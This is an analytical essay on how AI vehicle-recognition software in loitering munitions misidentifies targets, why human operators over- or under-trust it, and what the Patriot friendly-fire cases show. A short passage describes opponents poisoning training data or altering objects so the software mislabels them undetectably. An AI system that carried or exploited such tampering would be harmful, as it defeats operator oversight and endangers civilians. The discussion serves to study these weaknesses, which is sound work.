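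Shaya then gave the network pictures at the test angle for most vehicle types and withheld them for a few. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few types fell to 9 per cent, from 22 per cent when the network had no pictures of any type at that angle. The network assigned most pictures of them to the types it had better examples of. The software cannot correctly identify a vehicle type that is new to it, because its list has no label for that type.

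The system may fail to recognize a damaged tank, such as one that has lost its turret, because it no longer resembles the tanks in the training pictures. It may also recognize a burnt-out tank that still resembles them closely, and the operator then sees a correct label on a wreck that nobody needs to attack.

The score does not measure how familiar the scene is in any of these cases. Engineers can add separate software to detect unfamiliar scenes. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such tools and finds that those examining a batch of pictures generally detect shifts better but take longer, while those judging one picture at a time are fast but only modestly effective. A munition on its final approach would need the fast kind, so a wrong label in unfamiliar conditions will often come without a warning.

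### Learning the background

During training, a model can reduce its errors by using anything in the picture that separates the classes, whether or not it belongs to the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words. CLIP tended to label pictures with railway tracks in the background "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the object in front was unrelated.

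Shaya found the same kind of shortcut in MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified 99.1 per cent of the vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still got 73.3 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The training and test pictures share the same surroundings, so the network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it. Researchers had pointed this out as early as 2004.

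Using the vehicle alone, a network scored 98.5 per cent, so a network can learn to recognise the vehicle itself. But a test score of 99 per cent is not enough to tell whether a network has learned the vehicle or the background, which matters when the ground changes. On the set of 40 civilian vehicles, a network trained on pictures from two simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on other pictures from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on pictures from a factory, a city and a wood. When Shaya trained and tested it without the background, its score in the new places rose to 30.8 per cent. The background therefore accounts for some of the failure, but most of it has other causes. A larger model that had first been trained on about 180,000 radar pictures relied on the background even more.

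Engineers' methods for countering such shortcuts do not always work. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests standard methods on artificial pictures of four types of car in four settings, and most of them fail almost completely. The paper's own method, which trains the model on objects moved to other backgrounds, does much better.

Some evidence suggests that changed backgrounds mainly cause misses. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects in ordinary photographs onto new natural backgrounds. The five detectors they tested missed 90 to 227 per cent more objects, while false alarms fell by 33 to 61 per cent. False alarms may have fallen partly because the researchers used only backgrounds without detectable objects of their own. A simple explanation for the contrast with Shaya's results is that Shaya's network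 had to name a vehicle type for every picture, whereas a detector can leave an object unmarked.

People in a vehicle are safer if the software fails to detect it, but missed detections can endanger others. If the software draws a box around a tank but not around the people standing beside it, the operator may take the missing boxes to mean that nobody is there.

A wrong label based on an object's background is also hard for an operator to catch, because she has learned similar associations. For example, a lorry on a churned-up track near the front looks military to her too.

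### Wrong and outdated labels

Developers measure a detector's accuracy against the same kind of labels it learned from. If the training and test labels contain the same mistake, the detector learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct.

Labelling by hand is slow, so some developers let software propose the boxes and ask a person to accept or reject each one. Panev and colleagues did this with two general-purpose models. The person checking accepted 69 per cent of the boxes in pictures of desert around Phoenix, 65 per cent in Miami and 48 per cent in industrial parts of Los Angeles. Without the check, about half of the boxes labelled as vehicles in the Los Angeles training pictures would have been wrong.

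A label can also be correct but too broad. To compare detectors with different lists of classes, Liezenga and colleagues merged all relevant classes into "person" and "vehicle". "Vehicle" covered tanks as well as vans and, for one training collection, ambulances and hot-air balloons. They accepted this for a laboratory comparison, but wrote that an operator would have to judge how threatening each detected vehicle or person was.

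Other labels go out of date. Suppose a developer has labelled a certain armoured carrier as an enemy vehicle, and friendly troops then capture some and drive them. The screen would show a box around the carrier and a high score, because it is the type of vehicle the software learned to find. The operator could check every visible detail and find that it matched, even though friendly troops were driving the vehicle.

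### Civilian look-alikes

From above, an excavator or a harvester can look much like an armoured vehicle, and armies use many of the same lorries and pickups as civilians. A distant camera does not capture the small details that distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Developers can add pictures of look-alikes to the training data, but only of those they anticipate.

An operator who checks the software's label sees the same few pixels, or a worse copy of them, so a resemblance that misled the software is likely to mislead her too. Her agreement therefore adds little evidence that the label is right. A closer view would help both her and the software, but the closer the munition gets, the less time she has to call it off.

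### Deliberate deception

Armies have long used camouflage and decoys to fool human observers. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes two more ways an opponent could deceive machine-learning software, by tampering with its training data or by changing how objects look so that the software mislabels them. Neither the operator nor the software can detect corrupt training data during an attack, because the software is working as it was trained to and the operator sees an ordinary vehicle with an ordinary label and a high score.

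The group wants to keep humans involved partly because they can recognise manipulation that software cannot. This is plausible when the altered object would look odd to a person with a clear picture of it. Human involvement helps less against a decoy good enough to fool people too.

Deception also makes error rates from earlier tests less useful, because an opponent who has found a weakness will try to cause the same error again. The error may then occur more often than it would by accident.

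### Why most flags can be wrong

Even accurate software will mostly raise false alarms if targets are rare enough. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are targets. The software finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 targets and 19.8 of the 990 other vehicles, so only about 32 per cent of its flags are targets. An operator who approved every flag would attack about two non-target vehicles for every target.

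In general, if $b$ is the share of vehicles that are targets, $s$ the share of targets that the software finds and $f$ the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are targets is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With $s$ at 95 per cent and $f$ at 2 per cent, the result depends heavily on how common targets are:

| Targets per 1,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are targets |
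|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 400 | 380 | 12 | 97% |

A person can change these odds before the software starts. Suppose a reconnaissance team has seen eight of the ten targets in one field, along with twelve other vehicles, and the operator limits the search to that field. The software now flags 7.6 targets and 0.24 other vehicles on average, so 97 per cent of its flags are targets. This share is higher because the person who chose the field had already excluded 980 vehicles, not because the software improved. Those 980 include the other two targets, which the search will miss.

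This assumes that the 2 per cent still holds in the new place. If unfamiliar terrain raised it to 5 per cent in the original area, the software would flag 49.5 wrong vehicles on average, and only 16 per cent of the flags would be targets. The field is also less safe than it seems if the twelve other vehicles are of a kind the software confuses with tanks.

Tests can also give a false impression. In the same example, 98 per cent of the flags would be correct on a test range where half of the vehicles are targets. If engineers calibrated the confidence scores there, the scores would be far too high for ordinary traffic.

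### Object type and legal status

An attack can be unlawful even if the software identifies the target correctly. Under the laws of war, an object is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank normally meets the first condition by its nature, but a lorry usually meets it only by its use, and it may carry shells one day and flour the next. Even software that recognised lorries perfectly would have no information about their cargo.

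One of UNN's interviewees said that software selects the targets in Ukraine's long-range strikes on Russian logistics. If so, the evidence that a lorry is military has to come mostly from the people who chose the road and the hour of the strike. They may know, for instance, that only army traffic uses that road.

The problem is worse with people. It is unlawful to attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but the soldier's uniform and rifle may look the same as before. The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested did best at finding people who appeared large in the picture, the only task on which any of them passed 60 per cent on the stricter score. But detecting a person does not establish whether that person is a lawful target. Developers could add a class for raised hands, but people surrender in other ways, and a wounded soldier may not move. A soldier may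 also surrender after the operator has approved the strike.

Bode and Watts want states to prohibit weapons that choose targets by sensor from targeting people, and to limit them to objects that are military by nature. The software would then choose only objects whose type usually shows that they are lawful targets, though a tank's crew may be climbing out to surrender. Software could not choose lorries, and an army that relies on such strikes would be reluctant to accept that limit. Loitering munitions built as anti-personnel weapons could not select people by themselves.

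### What a hit rate measures

Makers can cite battlefield results as evidence that their software works. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, Ryan Tseng, president of Shield AI, says munitions assisted by its Hivemind software strike targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts. Shield AI sells the software, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

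A hit rate also depends on which munitions are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, loses 40 on the way and hits something with 45 of the remaining 60. The hit rate is 75 per cent of the munitions that arrived, or 45 per cent of those launched. "Hit" could mean striking the vehicle or disabling it.

However the company counts, a hit does not show that anyone identified the vehicle correctly. It shows only that the software kept track of a vehicle the operator had marked, or that the munition reached one the software had chosen. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, a force whose munitions hit every flagged vehicle would have a hit rate of 100 per cent, even though two-thirds of those vehicles would be the wrong ones.

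Anyone using hits to judge how well the software identifies targets would have to establish what each object was from evidence other than the software's label. They would also have to include strikes without good footage, because armies have little reason to publish video of their mistakes.

### Tired and jammed pilots

Imperfect software can still do better than an exhausted person with a bad picture. Despite its warnings, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that software can sort through more sensor data than any human team and can keep working when the link fails. One of UNN's interviewees said that the software takes over when distance, or the need to react within fractions of a second, prevents the operator from fully controlling the drone. Under jamming, the software on board can also have a better picture than the pilot. It applies the same weights to every picture and doesn't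 get tired as a pilot does.

People make terrible identification errors without any software, as in the Afghan strike on girls cutting grass. So software may well already make fewer mistakes at some tasks than a pilot whose link is jammed. The argument is most convincing when the software only follows a vehicle that the operator marked while her picture was still clear, because she has already identified it. It is weaker when the software has to find and identify a new target after the link has failed. The software can then make every kind of error described above, and nobody can stop the attack.

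UNN's interviewees give reasons for trusting software under jamming, but no error rates for software or pilots. A fair comparison would test both on the same scenes, including some with look-alikes and some with no targets, and would degrade the pilot's picture as jamming does. It would count wrong strikes as well as hits, and would let the pilot decline to attack, since a pilot who can't see what is in front of the drone may not strike.

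## Do people defer too much to a machine's identification?

An operator who must approve the targets that a munition's software proposes is there to catch the software's mistakes. If she approves nearly everything, the weapon still counts as semiautonomous, but it hits wrong targets about as often as it would without her. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

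People also tend to make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as or better than a person's. Military crews have made both kinds of mistake, with Patriot missiles in 2003 and aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988. Experiments have also found both, and their results conflict less than they seem to when you compare what each experiment counted.

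### Wrong approvals, missed objects and inattention

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice. For example, an operator approves a strike on a combine harvester because the software labelled it a tank. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator overlooks people beside a tank because the software drew no box around them, or fails to abort a strike that has drifted onto the wrong vehicle because no warning appeared.

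Complacency can lead to either error. It means watching less closely than the situation requires, usually because the machine has worked well so far. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that people with automation bias monitor both the system and the task less than the system's accuracy or the task's importance warrants. Some weapons encourage this by leaving the operator with little to do but wait during the search. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, weapons now in development let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may strike, while AI takes over more of the sensing, targeting and even some of the judgement.

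Better software can make people less likely to catch the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are wrong, and an operator who is used to seeing errors catches 8 of them and approves the other 2. After an upgrade, only 2 flags in 100 are wrong, but she now sees errors so rarely that she catches only one in five, and approves 1.6 wrong flags on average. The software makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but she approves only 20 per cent fewer. The upgrade is still worth having, but if she had kept catching 80 per cent of the errors, she would have approved only 0.4 wrong flags on average.

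Her own experience won't correct this. She catches one error in every 250 flags, so if nobody tells her about the ones she missed, the software appears to be right 99.6 per cent of the time, when it is actually right 98 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and how far attention drops will depend on the person and the task, but an operator who misses errors will tend to overestimate the software's accuracy.

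### How much deference is too much?

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. Overreliance means acting on its output when the available evidence does not justify doing so. Whether a person has relied too much therefore depends on how accurate the machine and the person are, and on what the person could have known about the accuracy of both.

The simplest case is a question with two possible answers, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Suppose a person is right with probability $p$, an adviser is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the adviser is

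$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}$$

Whenever the adviser is more accurate than the person ($q > p$), it is right in more than half of their disagreements. If the person is right 70 per cent of the time and the adviser 90 per cent, the adviser is right in about 79 per cent of their disagreements, and the person should normally give way. If the adviser is only guessing, it is right in 30 per cent of them, and the person should keep their own answer.

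Counting only how often people change their answers therefore can't show whether they defer too much. The formula is only a rough guide for a munition operator, because she and the software often work from the same blurred image of a vehicle and make the same mistake.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Some of the strongest evidence of overreliance comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which reports a laboratory experiment with 135 students and an online one with 423 American adults. Each participant played the operator of an armed drone that visited twelve places. At each place, the participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or friendly civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember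 which symbol it had carried.

A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed with the participant half of the time, regardless of who was right. The participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

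When the robot agreed, people kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed them 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but after a disagreement only 53.8 per cent of final answers were. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot disagreed in half of the trials, so the average loss over the whole task was about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

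Random advice does this much damage because most of the answers it contradicts are right. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time is also right in 72 per cent of the cases where random advice disagrees with her, so each time she gives way, she is more likely to be abandoning a right answer than correcting a wrong one.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, people deferred to a projected robot about as often as to a life-sized one in the room. Online, they reversed 67.9 per cent of contested answers for a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent for a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A munition's display is much more like the text box, so we can't assume that its lack of a face would make people resist it.

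Most participants seem to have deferred to the robot because they thought it was better at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them, with confidence of about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 67 for those who kept theirs.

The participants' trust in the robot was misplaced but understandable. The robot had told them it was programmed to process such pictures, though it also said it could make mistakes. The symbol was gone, so they could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers. Their results do show that people who are unsure and have no way to check defer very easily.

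It is mildly reassuring that participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to dissuade people from a strike than to persuade them to make one.

### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants used a short guide to features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each answer and some features partly or entirely hidden.

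In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In some rounds, as a control, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

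People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure isn't directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' 58 and 67 per cent, which cover only disagreements. The 23 per cent also includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, which happens about half of the time with random advice. If nearly all the changes came after a disagreement, people changed their answers in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

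It is hard to say whether that was too often. Participants got an average of 2.65 rounds out of 5 right, when guessing would give 2.5. Most of them were close to guessing, and so was the adviser, so changing an answer made little difference to their chance of being right. But if they believed the adviser's description, they should have changed their answers far more often. Someone who is right 53 per cent of the time, and takes "extensive testing" to mean that the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, should expect the adviser to be right in about 89 per cent of disagreements. Giving way in only half of them would be relying too little on the advice as it was described, though too much given its real accuracy.

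Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people in the middle range of knowledge about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

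The curve is suggestive, but it shows only who changed their answers, and a change can be an improvement. Another of their results bears more directly on judgement. Among people who had done badly when practising, those with more AI background more often changed a wrong answer to a right one instead of the reverse. Accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background from about 50 per cent to nearly 70.

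Participants followed a human analyst most often when both advisers were supposedly well tested, and an algorithm most often when both were still in training. Perhaps they assumed that even unfinished software was better than an untrained analyst.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

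Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates. In the tables, the public changed their answers in 0.23 of rounds and the cadets in 0.14, but in the text the rates are 0.116 and 0.065. The tables cover every round with advice, 6,254 for the public and 2,072 for the cadets. Adding the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, would lower the rates only to about 0.20 and 0.12, so it does not explain the difference. The researchers do not state what the lower rates are a share of. Those rates are about half of the higher ones, so they may count only switches toward wrong advice, but this is a guess.

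The tables' rates are safer to use because their base is known. The choice makes little difference to the comparison between the two groups, since the cadets switched 61 per cent as often as the public according to the tables and 56 per cent as often according to the text. Assuming again that nearly all switches followed a disagreement, the public gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 per cent.

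Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against the guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 per cent), and the cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). But the advice was wrong in only about half of these rounds. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and sex, they estimate that 18.2 per cent of the public's answers and 8.3 per cent of the cadets' followed that advice.

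These figures probably understate the problem. Wrong advice can mislead only people who had the right answer, since everyone else already agrees with it. In practice rounds, the public got 52 per cent right and the cadets 77 per cent. If they did about as well in the easier test rounds, wrong advice led the public to abandon roughly a third of their right answers and the cadets roughly a tenth. This crude estimate suggests that the cadets' advantage was larger than the published rates imply.

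Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because, although they define aversion as rejecting correct advice, they appear to count everyone who received correct advice and did not switch, including people whose first answer was already right. The cadets received correct AI advice in about 260 of the easier rounds. At their practice accuracy, their first answer would have been wrong in only about 60 of these. Even if they had guessed, it would have been wrong in only about 130. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. In most of these, the cadets must have already agreed with the AI, so the article provides little evidence about how often either group rejected good advice.

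It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers from one course at an American academy and were mostly men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. The public had taken the test in 2022, before chatbots became common. When Kahn and colleagues included practice accuracy and an index of AI background in their statistical model, neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being a cadet still did. The cadets' advantage therefore doesn't seem to have come from anything the index measured.

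The cadets' attitudes may have contributed. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (a rate of 0.085, against 0.046 otherwise), whereas the matched public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The descriptions were false, because the advice was equally random in both cases, so the cadets gained nothing from the normally sensible habit of trusting a tested system more. An operator who adjusts her trust to a weapon's test record likewise depends on the record being honest and on the tests matching the conditions she is in.

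### Soldiers who trusted the machine too little

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) wrote that researchers knew very little about when and why people show algorithm aversion, choosing a human forecaster over a superior algorithm. They argued that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Later experiments suggest that obvious mistakes put people off more than equally large ones that are hard to spot.

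If this applies to munition operators, they will lose trust in the software over the wrong errors. An operator who sees it label a haystack "tank" may stop trusting it, although she would have caught that mistake anyway. But she will keep trusting it however many harvesters it labels "tank" if she cannot tell that they are harvesters.

*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), the largest of the military studies, rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. The aversion was especially marked when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm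 to civilians and their property.

This result deserves a lot of weight because the participants were soldiers and the interface resembled a real one. But reluctance to approve a strike that could kill many civilians isn't necessarily a bias. The laws of war and ordinary morality require soldiers to ask for better evidence as the possible harm grows. A soldier's reluctance is aversion to the software only if she would have accepted the same evidence from a person, or if the software's identifications were more accurate than hers.

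Shandler and colleagues also found that adding explanations to the interface reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is an improvement if people accepted more of the right recommendations without also accepting more of the wrong ones. The drop in aversion alone does not show that they did, because an explanation that only made the software more persuasive would also reduce aversion. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

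Another military experiment found neither bias. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to act as gunners of a remotely controlled weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated vision software, and some of the labels were false.

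True labels did not significantly improve the cadets' decisions, nor did false labels significantly worsen them. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, cadets were less likely to decide correctly when he held a camera than when he held a rifle.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes, partly because the instructions had warned them that the labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate effect of the labels in either direction. Still, the result makes it unlikely that cadets simply shot anyone with a threatening label when they could see the person for themselves.

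### Why the results differ

Whether people could check the advice seems to explain the different results best. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not check it, and deferred to it in most disagreements. The aircraft test allowed some checking, and people deferred less often, though more in the harder rounds, where more of the aircraft was hidden. The Australian cadets watched the scene themselves, and the labels had no detectable effect. But the experiments also differed in many other ways, and none varied only the quality of the evidence. A munition operator with a clear camera picture would resemble the Australian cadets, while one with a frozen picture, or a vehicle a few dozen pixels wide, would be closer to Holbrook's participants, who were trying to remember a symbol that had vanished.

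Skill at the task also makes people less likely to defer too much. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers in more than 25 per cent of rounds with AI advice, while those who got every practice round right did so in 18 per cent. This partly explains the difference between the cadets and the public. For an operator, the relevant skill is recognising vehicles from the air, which she could easily lose if software does most of the recognising.

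High stakes do not reliably make people sceptical. The Israeli personnel became more averse as the possible harm to civilians grew, but participants shown pictures of children by Holbrook and colleagues still deferred to a random robot. Perhaps the stakes affect people's willingness to strike more than their trust in the machine. Someone who fears killing civilians has a reason to refuse a machine's recommendation to attack, but that fear gives her no reason to distrust a machine that identifies the people below as civilians. Nobody could die in any of these experiments, however, and real danger to one's own side might make people more willing to strike.

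Time pressure explains less of this deference than one might expect. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' task could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, yet they deferred more than people who had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. Extra time does not help someone who has nothing to inspect, but a few more seconds could greatly help an operator who has a usable picture.

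The findings conflict partly because researchers use different comparisons. When the advice is random, any willingness to follow it counts as overtrust. When researchers compare software with a human analyst who gives the same advice, people can show algorithm aversion by trusting the software less, yet still accept too many wrong recommendations from both. So the Israeli result does not refute the finding that people overtrust unreliable software, and the experiments with random advice do not show that people would overtrust software that is usually right.

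None of these tasks involved operating a loitering munition. The Australian task was the closest, because gunners viewed a camera image with labeled boxes and decided whether to shoot. But they did not have to supervise a search, judge a target while the weapon was diving toward it, or watch other munitions at the same time.

The order of events also differs. In the American experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice. A munition operator usually sees the box and label first, so she never forms an independent opinion. This probably makes deference more common than in the experiments, and harder to notice. Errors of omission could be even worse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only errors of commission, because participants could change an answer only when advice appeared. In the field, an operator must sometimes act when the screen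 shows nothing.

### What the operator's check is worth

The cost of deference can be worked out for the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, in which the software flagged on average 9.5 targets and 19.8 other vehicles. What matters is how many flags of each kind the operator rejects:

| Flags the operator rejects | Targets approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved vehicles that are targets |
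|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32.4% |
| 20% of false flags, 1% of true ones | 9.4 | 15.8 | 37.3% |
| Half of all flags, at random | 4.8 | 9.9 | 32.4% |
| 80% of false flags, 5% of true ones | 9.0 | 4.0 | 69.5% |

The deferential operator, who rejects 20 per cent of the false flags, barely improves on the software. Compared with the careful operator, who rejects 80 per cent, she gains less than half a target and approves about twelve more strikes on the wrong vehicles. She is formally the human in the loop, but she provides little of the protection that people expect from that role.

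An operator who distrusts the software and rejects, without looking, every second vehicle it flags will halve the number of wrong strikes, but she will also miss half of the real targets. The share of her strikes that hit the wrong vehicle stays the same, because she can lower it only by telling real targets from false ones.

If $r$ is the share of false flags she rejects and $m$ the share of true flags she rejects by mistake, her check multiplies the ratio of targets to other vehicles by

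$$\frac{1-m}{1-r}$$

This ratio is 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.20) for the careful operator, about 1.24 for the deferential operator, and 1 for the operator who rejects flags at random.

Even a careful check can't make up for a bad choice of search area. If only one of 1,000 vehicles is a target, the software flags an average of 0.95 targets and 19.98 other vehicles. An operator who rejects 80 per cent of false flags and 5 per cent of true ones would still approve more than four wrong vehicles for every target.

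Caution has a military disadvantage when targets are common. With 400 targets among the 1,000 vehicles, the software flags 380 targets and 12 other vehicles. The careful operator approves about 7 fewer wrong vehicles than the deferential one, but passes up about 15 more targets. A commander under pressure to destroy tanks might prefer the deferential operator, and so might the operator's own side if those tanks are advancing on it.

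An operator's habits may also carry over from one area to another. Where 400 vehicles in 1,000 are targets, 97 per cent of the software's flags are right, and she may reasonably get used to approving them quickly. If she moves to an area where 10 in 1,000 are targets, the software looks the same and shows similar scores, but only 32 per cent of its flags are right. Unless someone tells her how rare targets are there, she has no obvious reason to slow down until she discovers a mistake.

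The rejection rates in the table are invented, and none of the experiments provides real ones for munition operators. Operators could easily reject 80 per cent of false flags if most were haystacks, but perhaps could not if most were vehicles that look like tanks from above. An army that wants to know how reliable its operators' approvals are would have to measure both rates under realistic conditions, using pictures in which it already knows what every vehicle is.

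## What do real incidents show?

The best-documented cases involve air defence systems, not loitering munitions. In 2003, US Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had labelled as enemy missiles. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after reporting that it was diving towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. In each case, people decided to fire. Investigators could question them afterwards and examine at least some of the recorded data. They cannot count on having both after a loitering munition has blown itself up.

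### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects in the air by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

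An RAF board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault that the crew didn't know about, most likely a failed power supply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the battery reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. It also hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

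The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

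On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

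Central Command did not say publicly why anyone had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the summary gave no details. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such accidents. Patriot's software followed criteria that people had written, so an accident can remain partly unexplained even when the system is far easier to understand than a trained detector.

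Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced both accidents to decisions made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it.) Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers never fully fixed this, and crew training did not include a warning about it. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its users learned to trust it without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

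Hawley calls the result automation bias, but he warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. The Tornado case supports him. The operators had very little evidence apart from the software's "missile" label. The missing IFF reply was not an independent warning, because the software used it as one of its criteria for recognising a missile. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Operators who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that a missing reply meant an enemy.

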